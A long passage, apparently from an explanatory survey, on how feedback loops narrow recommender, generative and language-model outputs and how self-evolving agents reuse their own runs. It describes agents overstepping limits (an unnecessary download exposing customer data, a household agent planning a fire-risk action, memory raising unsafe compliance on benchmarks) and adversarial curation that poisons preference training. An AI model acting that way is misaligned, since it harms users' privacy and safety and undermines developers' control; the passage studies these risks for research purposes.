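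The measure of individual diversity covers only how evenly a shopper's purchases are spread across categories, so someone who buys equally from three categories scores as more diverse than someone who buys from thirty but mostly from one. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent rise in individual diversity came from repeat purchases of a few items that were already popular. The tenth of shoppers who bought least hardly changed.

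Field evidence is more limited and less consistent. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a controlled experiment by Lee and Hosanagar on an online retail site, in which recommendations based on other customers' behaviour made individuals' purchases more varied but total sales less varied, as in most of the simulations. But they also cite studies of Spotify in which recommendations reduced the variety of what people listened to.

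Even a well-run field experiment may not isolate the effect of the feedback loop. Comparing customers who see recommendations with customers who don't measures the whole effect of recommendations, including any part that would occur if the system never retrained on its own log. Isolating the loop would require a second recommender of the same kind, trained on data that earlier recommendations didn't influence. Platforms rarely allow such experiments, and those they do allow tend to be short, so most evidence about long-run effects comes from simulations.

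### Correcting for what users saw

In the two-video example, dividing each video's clicks by the number of users who saw it gives 50% for both. Another way to make this correction is to weight each click by one divided by the probability that the site would show that video. A click on A then counts as 1/0.6 and a click on B as 1/0.4, so A's 30 clicks and B's 20 each come to 50. Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is the probability of being shown.

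The method cannot correct for items that had no chance of appearing, because the log contains nothing to weight. If an item had a tiny chance, a single click on it can dominate the result. A click on an item with a 0.1% chance of appearing counts as much as 500 clicks on an item with a 50% chance.

Many recommenders create the first problem by design, because they never suggest the same item to the same person twice. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) introduces a method called causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL), which fills in the missing data using ratings from rounds when the item could still appear. CAFL changes only the training weights, so developers can add it to most existing recommenders.

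The simplest version covers a system that recommends one item to one user at each step and never repeats a pairing. If there are *N* possible pairings of users and items, a rating collected at step *s* has this weight at a later step *t*:

*N*/(*N* − *s*) × [*t* − *s* + (*N* − *t*)/(*N* − *s* + 1) × 1/*P*]

Here *P* is the probability that the system chose that pairing at step *s*. The term *t* − *s* makes up for the later steps in which the pairing could no longer appear. If the system recommends at random, *P* is 1/(*N* − *s* + 1) and every rating has the same weight, *N*, so the correction changes nothing.

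Suppose there are 100 pairings, and the system is at step 20. A rating from step 10 would have a weight of 100 if recommendations were random. The weight would fall to 20 if the system had been ten times as likely as chance to choose that pairing, and rise to 189 if it had been half as likely as chance.

Krauth and colleagues tested the correction on simulated data with 3,000 users and 1,000 items. The mean squared error of predicted ratings was 2.00 without correction, 1.99 with weights based on an item's popularity, 1.90 with the best earlier method and 1.82 with CAFL, about 9% lower than without correction. The test suited the method because even low-ranked items had a tenth of the chance of a top-ranked one, which kept the weights moderate.

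### Feedback does not always make users alike

In the same study, Krauth and colleagues question whether feedback is what makes users alike. They compared a recommender trained on its own log with the same recommender trained on ratings of randomly chosen items. Both made personalised recommendations, so any difference between them came from the training data.

In a simulation based on MovieLens ratings, the recommender trained on its own log made users more alike, and CAFL reduced the effect. But in a version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation, the recommender trained on its own log made users less alike than one trained on random data did, and CAFL made them more alike than no correction did.

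This doesn't directly contradict Chaney and colleagues, who compared recommenders with an ideal system. A model that represents taste with a few dimensions can treat different people as the same even if its data is perfectly random. The ideal system has no such limitation, so comparing a recommender with it measures the effects of feedback and of a simple model together. Comparing with random data separates the two effects. This suggests that developers who find users becoming alike should check the model as well as the log, since reweighting the log can't fix a model that is too simple.

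### When tastes move towards the outputs

CAFL assumes that a user would respond to an item the same way at any step, although it can be extended to handle changing tastes. If seeing an item more often makes people like it more, correcting for exposure no longer recovers a fixed preference.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) study a loop in which users choose among a generative model's outputs, the next model trains on their choices, and the users' tastes then shift towards what that model produces. The choice rule is the one Ferbach and colleagues used for fixed tastes.

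The theory describes each output *x* by a list of features, φ(*x*), and the users' shared taste by a list of the same kind, *w*. The reward for an output is the sum of the products of matching entries, so it is high when the output has the features users like. Without reference data, each round changes the outputs' shares by the same rule as with fixed tastes, using the rewards that the current *w* gives. Tastes then move towards the new outputs:

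*w*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − β) × *w*ₜ + β × the average of φ(*x*) over the new model's outputs

Here β sets how quickly tastes move. It has nothing to do with the coefficient of the KL penalty.

Suppose a model draws only aeroplanes and cats, with 55% aeroplanes, and its users start out liking both equally. If their tastes were fixed, the split would stay at 55/45. The table shows what happens if their tastes instead move a tenth of the way towards the model's average output in each round, assuming that users choose from very many images and that their choices depend on reward as strongly as in the paper's main experiment.

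| Round | Aeroplanes, fixed tastes | Aeroplanes, moving tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | 55% |
| 3 | 55% | 59% |
| 5 | 55% | 70% |
| 7 | 55% | 88% |
| 10 | 55% | 99.8% |

If cats had started at 55%, they would have come to dominate. When users' tastes are fixed, the outputs they like most eventually dominate even if they start out rare. But if tastes change, there may be no lasting favourite to begin with, and the early shares can determine which output becomes one.

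Wei and colleagues prove that an output with a large enough early advantage takes over completely, provided no other output has the same features. If two outputs have the same features, users cannot favour one over the other, and both can persist.

The proof requires that the output already make up more than 75% of the total, or more than 87.5% if its features don't overlap with any other output's. Tastes must also start close to its features. The two-image example shows that a much smaller lead can be enough, but the theorem does not cover that case. Mixing enough reference data into every round removes the dependence on the starting point.

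The main experiment by Wei and colleagues provides little evidence about the effect of changing tastes. They repeatedly retrained an image generator that began with about 10% of its images in each of ten classes. When the simulated users initially wanted only aeroplanes, aeroplanes rose to over 95% of the images in 20 rounds. When they initially wanted only cats, cats became dominant instead. The same classes would have become dominant if tastes had stayed fixed. Tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the average output in each round, and varying this rate did not change the overall pattern. A better test would start with users who had no preference and give one class a small lead.

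The theory also assumes that all users share one taste, which always moves towards what they see. There is evidence that exposure to a model can shift people's opinions and writing, but people can also get bored. If repetition made aeroplanes less appealing, the change in taste would work against their lead instead of adding to it.

### Users who choose outputs to steer the next model

Anyone who knows that a company trains on users' choices can choose outputs to influence the next model, rather than choosing the ones they like. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that recruits people to use a rival's platform and pick outputs that the rival's real users dislike.

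In the theory, some users are malicious and follow a different reward. When users choose from very many outputs, the growth of an output's share is a weighted average of the growth each group would produce alone. In the earlier example, where users prefer watercolours to photographs by three to one, watercolours rose from 50% to 75% of the images in one round. If 20% of users are malicious and have the opposite preference, watercolours rise only to 65%.

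Over many rounds, watercolours still take over completely as long as no more than a quarter of the users are malicious. At 30% malicious users, watercolours settle at 90% of the images, and at 40% they settle at 70%. The malicious users keep some photographs in the output, so a more varied output is not always closer to what genuine users want.

Wei and Zhang derive a general condition under which the loop resists manipulation. If outputs that score highly with malicious users also tend to score highly with genuine ones, genuine users' average reward keeps rising towards its maximum. If those outputs tend to score poorly with genuine users instead, this rise is no longer guaranteed, although the loop may still recover. The watercolour example with 20% malicious users is such a case.

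Their experiments with an image generator suggest that well-chosen manipulation can do more harm than this example implies. The simulated genuine users ranked ten classes of image, with aeroplanes first. When an attacker altered the 20% of comparisons expected to do the most damage to the learned preferences, the model came to produce mostly the least liked classes. When the researchers altered the same proportion at random, the model still produced a reasonable number of aeroplanes and cars, though results varied widely between runs. Image quality did not noticeably decline with or without an attack.

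Adding real images in each round brought the class proportions back towards those in the real data, but not towards what genuine users preferred. This helps a developer who wants to preserve the original variety, but not one who wants the model to learn from its users.

The experiments show that such manipulation is possible, but not how easy it would be on a real platform, since they used simulated preferences and assumed that the attacker knew how many of its changes would succeed. Wei and Zhang warn that filtering out unusual choices to counter this manipulation can also remove the genuine preferences of minority groups. In a click log, a small group with an uncommon taste can look much like a small group of saboteurs.

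## What experiments on language-model training have measured

Researchers who study language models rarely know the starting conditions as well as the designer of a recommender simulation, who decides what users like and what the system shows first. Zhao and colleagues knew them this well because they chose all of their models' training data. Karouzos and colleagues used the Olmo 3 models, which are openly documented.

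### One format takes over

The models in the maths experiment had 150 million or 1 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Most of them were trained on mathematical web pages and code, plus varying amounts of three collections of solved problems. A different language model wrote the solutions in each collection.

| Collection | Solved problems | Form of the solutions | Source of the solutions |
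|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | A Python function with a fixed name | GPT-3.5 |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Python code between special tags | Mixtral-8x7B |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Prose | Llama 3.1 405B |

Zhao and colleagues counted formats by searching a model's outputs for the function name and the tags, and treated everything else as prose. They then trained the models with RL on GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems. Their main method was PPO, which limits how far each update can change the model.

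One 150M-parameter model had learned from all three collections and at first used all three formats. By the end of its first pass through the training problems, it wrote almost exclusively in TinyGSM's format. Its accuracy also rose most during that pass. The researchers saw the same pattern with other mixtures, with one format displacing the rest.

With 64 sampled answers per problem, RL raised majority@64, the fraction of problems on which the most common answer is correct, by about 5%. Pass@64, the fraction on which at least one answer is correct, fell slightly towards the end. Both can happen if RL strengthens the model on some problems and weakens it on others. If the success rate on one problem rises from 30% to 60%, the correct answer is more likely to be the most common. If the rate on another problem falls from 3% to zero, majority@64 hardly changes, because the correct answer was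 already unlikely to be the most common. But the chance of at least one success in 64 tries falls from 86% to zero.

RL also made outputs more uniform within a single format. Zhao and colleagues trained one model only on TinyGSM, whose programs begin with a note restating the question. At first, the model put this note in single quotation marks in some programs and double in others. During RL it settled on one kind. Python accepts either, so the choice does not affect whether a program gives the right answer. Such a detail can spread by chance or by appearing alongside something that earns reward, as may have happened with the goblins.

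### Starting share and accuracy do not settle the outcome

In most runs with the small models, RL made the models mainly use the format that had been most accurate before training. The table shows one such run and two exceptions.

| Model and training data | Most common format before RL | Most accurate format before RL | Format that took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M, TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 (62%) | TinyGSM | TinyGSM |
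| 150M, TinyGSM and eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 1B, all three collections | One of the code formats | TinyGSM | Prose |

The two small models started with similar shares, but doubling one source reversed the outcome. The model trained on eight copies of that source also ended up less accurate, and its accuracy fell further near the end of training. Zhao and colleagues repeated both runs with GRPO and got the same winners, so chance during RL is unlikely to explain the reversal.

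The reversal may have occurred because the plain policy gradient gives larger updates to common behaviours. If the two formats start at 62% and 28% of outputs and all other outputs are wrong, the common format at first gains ground on the rarer one unless the rarer one's accuracy is at least 9% higher in relative terms. The extra copies could have reduced the difference in accuracy to below this threshold, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

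The 1B result needs another explanation, because prose was the rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM, so it should have lost if each format's success rate had stayed fixed. Unless chance gave prose an early lead, its success rate must have improved during training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better able to answer correctly in prose. A small pilot run can therefore be a poor guide to which behaviour will dominate in a larger model, even with identical training data.

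### The KL penalty and filtered fine-tuning

The main runs used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. Removing the penalty made little difference. Increasing the coefficient to 0.01 preserved some prose solutions in the model trained on all three collections, and pass@64 no longer fell. Accuracy on a single try stayed about the same.

The penalty coefficient that preserved variety with PPO did not do so with GRPO, and the model still converged on TinyGSM's format. The software subtracted the penalty from the reward in PPO, but added an estimate of it to the training loss in GRPO. The same coefficient may therefore preserve variety in one implementation but not in another.

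Filtered fine-tuning changed the shares much less than RL did. After three rounds, the 150M model trained on all three collections had shifted only slightly towards TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because they went back to the original base model in each round and fine-tuned it on solutions from the latest model.

Filtered fine-tuning also improved accuracy less than PPO did. A model trained on eight copies of TinyGSM reached 60% on GSM8K with PPO, but stayed below 45% after three rounds of filtered fine-tuning. The smaller shift in format may therefore reflect less progress in training. A fairer comparison would stop the PPO run at the same accuracy and count the formats there.

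The models improved on harder problems even though they converged on one format. RL used only school maths problems, but the 1B model trained on all three collections still improved from 33% to 44% accuracy on MATH-500, a harder test.

### Losses at each stage of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including maths, programming, summaries and stories. To measure variety, they sampled 16 answers to each prompt and calculated the average embedding distance between them. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and RL. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage, averaged over all tasks.

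| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% |
| After SFT | 38% | 62% |
| After DPO | 34% | 39% |
| After RL | 38% | 34% |

Karouzos and colleagues link the difference after SFT to the training data. Think's examples came from two models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. They advise developers who value variety to use more than two teacher models.

However, Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its SFT, not from the base model. Variety therefore fell to 38% after Think's SFT and rose to 62% after Instruct's. This suggests that later training can restore some lost variety, but it doesn't show how much a base model would lose if it were trained directly on the broader data. Besides being broader, Instruct's data left out the reasoning and included requests to call other software. A direct test would train two copies of the base model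 on the same prompts, one with answers from two models and the other with answers from ten.

It is hard to attribute the loss of variety to one training method, because the effect of each stage depends on the model it starts from. DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, but Think had little left by then. RL then had small effects in opposite directions on the two lines, although both used the same RL method. The average hides large differences between tasks. On GSM8K, the drop during Instruct's RL stage was equal to 37% of the base model's variety.

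### Hidden reasoning as a possible cause

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in Think's final answers after removing the reasoning that precedes them. A base model's answer includes its reasoning, so this removal alone could make Think look more uniform. The removal cannot explain the whole loss of variety, because Instruct has no separate reasoning and ended with slightly less variety than Think.

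The researchers also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, and report that this did not restore variety on any task. Their measurements support this for maths but not for summaries of Reddit posts, where the average distance between the final Think model's answers doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also became worse, with a language-model judge preferring them to reference summaries 13% of the time, down from 38%. Some of the recovered variety may therefore consist of poor summaries.

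### What happened when RL came first

The Olmo developers trained a third group of models, called RL-Zero, by applying RL directly to the base model. These models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, but that is not enough to conclude that RL preserves variety and that SFT and DPO destroy it.

But most of the RL-Zero models barely improved on these tests. Their accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 50% to 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A training run that changes a model very little preserves most of its variety.

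The two RL-Zero models that did improve substantially gave mixed results. One received rewards for following instructions. Its accuracy on IFEval, a test of instructions that software can check, rose from 45% to 60%, and the average distance between its answers rose from 0.349 to 0.397. The other received rewards for working programs and trained for longer than the earlier coding version. Its accuracy on the programming test HumanEval rose from under 20% to 67%. The distance between all its programs rose slightly, while the distance between correct ones fell from 0.123 to 0.071. The base model solved so few problems that the figures for correct programs are averages over quite different sets of problems.

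### Removed errors and lost alternatives

Training can make a model's answers more alike by removing errors or by removing alternative correct answers. Measuring the distance between just the correct answers helps distinguish the two. If training removes only errors, this distance stays the same while the distance between all answers falls. If both distances fall by the same amount, the whole loss of variety is among correct answers.

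On MBPP, a test of short programs, the average distance between all answers fell from 0.291 in the base model to 0.069 in Instruct, a drop of 0.222. Between correct answers it fell from 0.196 to 0.058, a drop of 0.138. About 62% of the overall drop therefore remains when only correct answers are counted. Karouzos and colleagues call this part genuine narrowing, but in their text they report it as 38% for MBPP. The table compares the percentages in their text with those calculated from their published distances.

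| Test | Genuine narrowing, as stated | Think, calculated | Instruct, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 83% | 95% | 91% |
| Three maths tests | 57–64% | 70–71% | 60–70% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% | 65% | 62% |

The stated figures may average over different models. For MBPP, 38% is also exactly the share of Instruct's drop that came from removing errors, so the text may have swapped the two shares. For HumanEval, the stated figure is less than 10%, which roughly agrees with the calculation for Instruct. The tests rank in the same order either way, and that order is more reliable than the exact percentages. Nearly all the narrowing on IFEval was among acceptable answers, while most of the narrowing on HumanEval came from removing errors.

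The tests also differ in how much variety among good answers a model can lose. An answer on IFEval is correct if it meets conditions such as a required format, and its content can otherwise vary freely, while a short program has to do one particular thing.

Another weakness is that each model's figure for how varied its correct answers are covers only the problems it solved at least twice, which for the base model are mostly the easier ones. If easy problems have fewer distinct solutions, the base model's correct answers look less varied than they would on the full test, and the calculation understates the narrowing. Comparing the models only on problems that both solved at least twice would remove this bias.

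Karouzos and colleagues argue that the loss of variety among correct answers makes majority voting less useful. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but hardly changed Think's 93%. However, voting counts only final answers, so correct solutions to a maths problem support the same number even if their methods differ. The benefit of voting depends mostly on how the errors are spread. If a model is right 40% of the time, the correct answer usually wins the vote when the errors are spread over many numbers, but usually loses when they all give the same one. The base model's large gain therefore shows that its errors were scattered, while Think had few errors for voting to correct.

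### Whether RL teaches anything new

The formats in the maths experiment all came from the models' original training data. This raises the question of whether RL can do more than amplify what a base model already does.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current methods do not. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning (RL) on maths, programming and problems with images, and in some tests gave each model up to 1,024 tries at a problem. The RL-trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. With 128 tries on Minerva, a maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version.

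For example, suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any try. RL raises the chance to 90% on seven of them and lowers it to zero on the other three. With one try per problem, the base model solves 5% of the problems on average and the trained model solves 63%. The base model overtakes the trained model at 24 tries per problem, and at 100 tries it solves over 99% of the problems, while the trained model solves 70%.

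The researchers saw a similar pattern during one of their own training runs. The model's single-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26% to 43%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) fell. On another test, RL increased the number of problems the model almost always solved, but also the number it never solved.

Someone who needs one good answer would still choose the trained model. But the lost successes matter in a training loop, because RL cannot reinforce a solution that never appears in its rollouts.

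### How strong the pass@k evidence is

With enough tries, a model can reach the correct number through faulty reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model and the RL-trained model had each solved 25 such problems. The base model reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of its 25, and the RL-trained model on 23. Lucky guesses do not explain the result on this test. The programming results show the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

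Their claim that the base model already contains every solution the trained model finds has weaker support. For two competition problems, they measured the base model's perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is to the model, on 16 solutions from the trained model. It was about the same as for the base model's own more typical solutions. But perplexity averages over every token. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, one crucial token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. A solution can therefore have ordinary perplexity and still contain a step that the base model would almost never take.

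Yue and colleagues also tried to preserve the wider range of solutions. Sampling 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 helped slightly. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's also helped slightly but did not close the gap. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 gave similar accuracy on one try but a much lower pass@128. Zhao and colleagues saw a benefit only at a coefficient ten times as large, so these results don't show that all KL penalties are harmful.

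By contrast, a model fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved more problems than its base model however many tries each was given. Its training data contained methods from outside the feedback loop.

Other experiments show that RL does not always lower pass@k. Karouzos and colleagues found that all six RL-Zero models they tested beat the base model at pass@16 on two sets of harder maths problems. This is compatible with the result from Yue and colleagues, because their base models often needed more than 16 tries to overtake the RL models. Zhao and colleagues found that pass@64 rose on competition problems after RL on school maths, though in one run it fell slightly on the school maths itself. Whether coverage shrinks may therefore depend on how the test problems compare with the training problems.

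### When the mix of problems explains amplification

A behaviour can become more common because a model has learned when to use it. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested this by giving a model two methods, each suited to a different kind of problem.

The problems used arithmetic modulo 11, where each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 11. Random symbols stood for the numbers, which made it harder for the model to rely on sums it had already learned. In an evaluation problem, the model might have to start with 7, add 3 and multiply by 4. In an inversion problem, it is given the result and has to find the starting number. Forward reasoning applies the steps in order and suits evaluation, while backward reasoning undoes each step from the end and suits inversion. Either method can solve both kinds of problem, but the less suitable one leads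 to an equation that the model often gets wrong.

Researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on forward solutions, backward solutions or a random mixture of both. All three versions reached about 80% accuracy on short problems. The forward model solved nearly all the evaluation problems but only 60 to 65% of the inversion problems, while the backward model was weaker on the evaluation problems. The mixed model often failed because it used one method or the other at random.

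The models' results then diverged during RL on longer problems. The forward model levelled off at about 60% and the backward model at about 50%, while the mixed model reached at least 95% on both kinds of problem. It had learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues next set the proportion of evaluation problems in the RL data to 50%, 75% or 90%. Each time, the share of forward reasoning ended at about the same percentage as the evaluation problems. The model still used backward reasoning where it worked best. Counting methods separately for each kind of problem would show this, whereas the overall rise from 50% to 90% could be mistaken for RL eliminating backward reasoning.

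Variety fell on any single problem because the model went from choosing a method at random to nearly always using one method. A measure that compares 16 answers to the same prompt, as in the Olmo 3 study, would count this as narrowing, although the model had dropped only the method less suited to the problem.

This differs from the takeover that Zhao and colleagues observed on school maths, where each format could be used for any problem, so keeping more than one was less useful. The arithmetic task was designed so that each kind of problem had a clear best method. Real tasks may fall anywhere between these two cases.

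### Shortcuts that the base model had not learned

Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods emerge during RL, but Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) did, in a task where software could check every step (*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*).

The task was to reduce a string of letters to a single target letter using fixed rules. For example, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The base model learned from sequences that applied one rule at a time. During RL, the model was then rewarded for reaching the target in the required format, without any check that the intermediate steps were valid. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, which was too short to solve the harder problems one rule at a time.

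The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 tries per problem. After RL, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 tries by combining rules, for instance by replacing "bae" with "a" in one step. These valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500. The model increasingly reused shortcuts it had already found.

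Filtered fine-tuning improved the model faster than RL at first but then levelled off. It also produced many more invalid shortcuts, which could still earn the reward if the final letter was right. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute this to filtered fine-tuning imitating successful rollouts without learning from failed ones. Suppose an invalid step appears in one of two successful rollouts and five of six failed ones. Filtered fine-tuning imitates both successes, including the invalid step. RL also learns from the failures, and it makes the step less likely because the step is more common among them (83%) than among the successes (50%).

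This explains only part of the difference, because filtering also makes the invalid step less common. The step appeared in six of the eight rollouts (75%) but is in only half of the retained examples. Both methods therefore reduce its frequency, and the argument does not explain why RL should reduce it so much more.

The researchers report a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on simplifying logical circuits. After reinforcement learning, it found valid shortened solutions within 16 tries that it had rarely produced in 1,024 tries before. It could also apply what it had learned to a kind of simplification that the training problems never required.

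### Why the studies disagree

The dispute is partly about what counts as new, so people could accept both sets of results and still disagree about whether RL created anything new. The shortcuts in the letter task combine rules the base model could already apply. Abdulsalam and colleagues call these shortcuts new strategies, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues treat learning to chain known steps together as an improvement to an existing strategy.

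The length limit also matters. The base model in the letter task knew all the rules it needed but had too little space to apply them one by one. Its failure in 1,024 tries shows that it rarely found shorter solutions, but the model might have succeeded with a longer limit. Yue and colleagues gave their base models far more room, allowing 16,384 tokens for each answer.

The length of training may explain some of the remaining difference. One of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained for 832 steps, while the shortcuts in the letter task began to spread only after thousands of steps. The two kinds of step are not equivalent, but a short run could end before a new combination becomes common. ProRL, an earlier study that Abdulsalam and colleagues cite, also argues that prolonged RL can train a model to solve problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive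 sampling. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change their result.

RL also needs some successes to reinforce. In the letter task, 60% of the training problems were short enough to solve one rule at a time, and the base model could already solve some of these. Practice on them let the model reach shortcuts that it could then use on harder problems. If it had trained only on the hardest problems, it would have received almost no reward at first.

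## Agents that learn from their own successful runs

The models in the previous experiments mostly wrote a single answer to each problem. An agent works in steps. It runs a command or opens a web page, reads the result and decides what to do next. Its trace is a whole run, which may contain dozens of actions, but the score often depends only on how the run ended. If developers reuse the successful runs, they reuse every action in them.

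### Three ways to reuse a run

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and a customer reports a broken kettle. The agent opens the order, checks the refund policy, downloads the customer's entire purchase history and issues the refund. The software marks the run as a success because the customer got her money, even though the download was unnecessary and exposed private data.

Developers can use filtered fine-tuning or RL to train the model on this run. The model then becomes more likely to take all four steps, including the download.

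They can also leave the model's weights unchanged and store the run in a memory. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that do this. Agent Workflow Memory turns past runs into reusable workflows. ReasoningBank has the agent judge each attempt and write short lessons from its successes and failures. When the next customer asks for a refund, the software adds the most relevant entries to the prompt, and the agent may download that customer's history too.

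A third option is to keep the model fixed and change the instructions and tools around it. In *HarnessEvolve* (2026), Jiang, Chu and colleagues have another agent edit the model's prompts, tools and skills, which are written instructions for one kind of task. If the download were written into the refund skill, the agent would read it as part of the standard procedure.

Adding new runs to the memory creates a feedback loop even without training. Suppose 60% of the stored refund runs include the download, and the agent retrieves three of them at random and copies what most of them did. At least two of the three will include the download 65% of the time, so about 65% of the new runs will include it. If the new runs replace the old ones each round, the share reaches 97% after five rounds. A starting share of 40% would instead fall to 3%. An agent that copied one retrieved run at random would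 keep the share at 60% on average, so the result depends on how the agent uses its memory.

### How an unnecessary step spreads

A success label doesn't show which steps mattered. In RL with GRPO, for example, every step in a run receives the same advantage. If six of eight runs succeed, each step in a successful run gets about +0.58 and each step in a failed run about −1.73. A download that appears in three of the six successes and one of the two failures becomes neither more nor less likely, because the positive and negative advantages cancel. If it happens to appear in four successes and no failures, training makes it more likely, though such accidents average out over many runs.

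As long as the download is more common in runs that include a useful step, selecting successful runs favours it, even if it makes no difference to success. Suppose the agent checks the refund policy in half of its runs, and succeeds in 90% of those and 60% of the rest. If the download occurs in 80% of the runs with the check and 20% of those without it, it occurs in 50% of all runs but 56% of the successful ones.

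| Run | Share of all runs | Success rate | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks policy, downloads history | 40% | 90% | 48% |
| Checks policy only | 10% | 90% | 12% |
| Downloads history only | 10% | 60% | 8% |
| Neither | 40% | 60% | 32% |

The download appears in 50% of all runs but 56% of the successful ones. If each new model copies the previous model's successful runs, and developers keep filtering in the same way, policy checks become more common, which raises the download's share to 73% after five rounds and 79% after ten.

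More precise credit assignment would not be enough to stop this. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO, also compares actions that different runs took from the same situation. Among runs that had already checked the policy, downloading would score the same as not downloading, so this comparison would neither favour nor discourage it. But training does reward checking the policy, and the download would still follow most of those checks. To get rid of the download, developers have to penalise it or remove it from the data.

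Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, take the second approach with agents that diagnose faults in cloud software. Before a successful run becomes training data, another agent removes retries and dead ends, leaving only the commands that led to the diagnosis. Training on 23 tasks raised the success rate on 63 others from 33.7% to 42.9%, although this comparison does not isolate the effect of removing those steps. A possible drawback is that the training data then contains no examples of how to recover from a wrong turn.

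Failed runs pose a similar problem, because later errors often follow from an earlier one. Jiang and colleagues therefore give the agent the correct answer, have it produce a run that reaches that answer by legitimate steps, and compare this run with the failed one to find where they first differ. Their system accepts an edit only if it raises accuracy on the current batch of tasks without lowering it on recent batches. This check protects useful steps, but it could also accept an unnecessary download that came with a useful edit.

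### Harmless experience and harmful requests

An unnecessary step can also become dangerous when an agent copies it into a different task. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested whether experience from harmless tasks makes agents less safe. They used seven language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, without changing the models' weights.

In the main experiment, the agents used Agent Workflow Memory to build a fixed memory from harmless tasks. Web agents built theirs from 812 ordinary tasks in WebArena, a collection of working test websites, and household agents from 269 chores in a simulated home. The agents then took separate tests of unsafe behaviour: 100 harmful browser tasks from BrowserART and 657 cases from the web part of Agent-SafetyBench for the web agents, and 269 hazardous instructions from SafeAgentBench for the household agents. The table shows how often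 the agents behaved unsafely with and without the memory.

| Test | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Rise across all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART | 37% to 50% | 17% to 23% | 6 to 14 points |
| Agent-SafetyBench (web) | 57% to 64% | 35% to 38% | 2 to 7 points |
| SafeAgentBench | 21% to 29% | 30% to 39% | 3 to 12 points |

Some of these increases are small, such as Claude's on BrowserART, which amounts to six tasks. But the rate rose in all 21 comparisons, which would be very unlikely if the memory had no effect.

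The researchers also tested ReasoningBank, whose memory grows as the agent works. Unsafe behaviour rose early and stayed above its starting level. In the longest run, after more than 800 steps of harmless experience, Qwen3-32B's rate of unsafe behaviour on Agent-SafetyBench had risen gradually from about 52% to over 55%, or roughly 20 more cases. It showed no sign of reversing, but the study reports only one run of this length.

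Longer prompts can also change a model's behaviour, so the researchers replaced the memory entries with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART was 37% without memory, 51% with ReasoningBank's entries and 38% with the extra instructions. The other models showed a similar pattern, so the increase came from the memory's content rather than its length.

The entries were mostly advice about getting things done. In one example, the advice was to find and activate key components, which is sensible for switching on a lamp. The agent's next instruction was to light a candle and put it in a cupboard, and it planned to do so despite the fire risk. According to another entry, extra steps may not harm a task as long as the main steps are carried out properly, which is the refund agent's habit stated as a general lesson.

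An agent has nothing to refuse in harmless tasks, so its memory of them contains examples of acting but none of refusing. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues consider this the main reason the memory makes agents less safe. Three annotators examined cases in which the memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and they attributed most of these cases to advice about carrying out actions. In the household test, however, they attributed 18 to 39% to the memory correcting the format of the agent's answers. In those cases, the agent may have become better at completing tasks in general, including harmful ones, without becoming less inclined to refuse.

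The researchers then added experience from 50 harmful tasks. Unsafe behaviour rose further when this experience showed only the agent completing the tasks. The rise was much smaller when refusals were included, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. A developer who stores only completed tasks would discard every refusal and so never see this trade-off.

### Seven of eight runs on the same route

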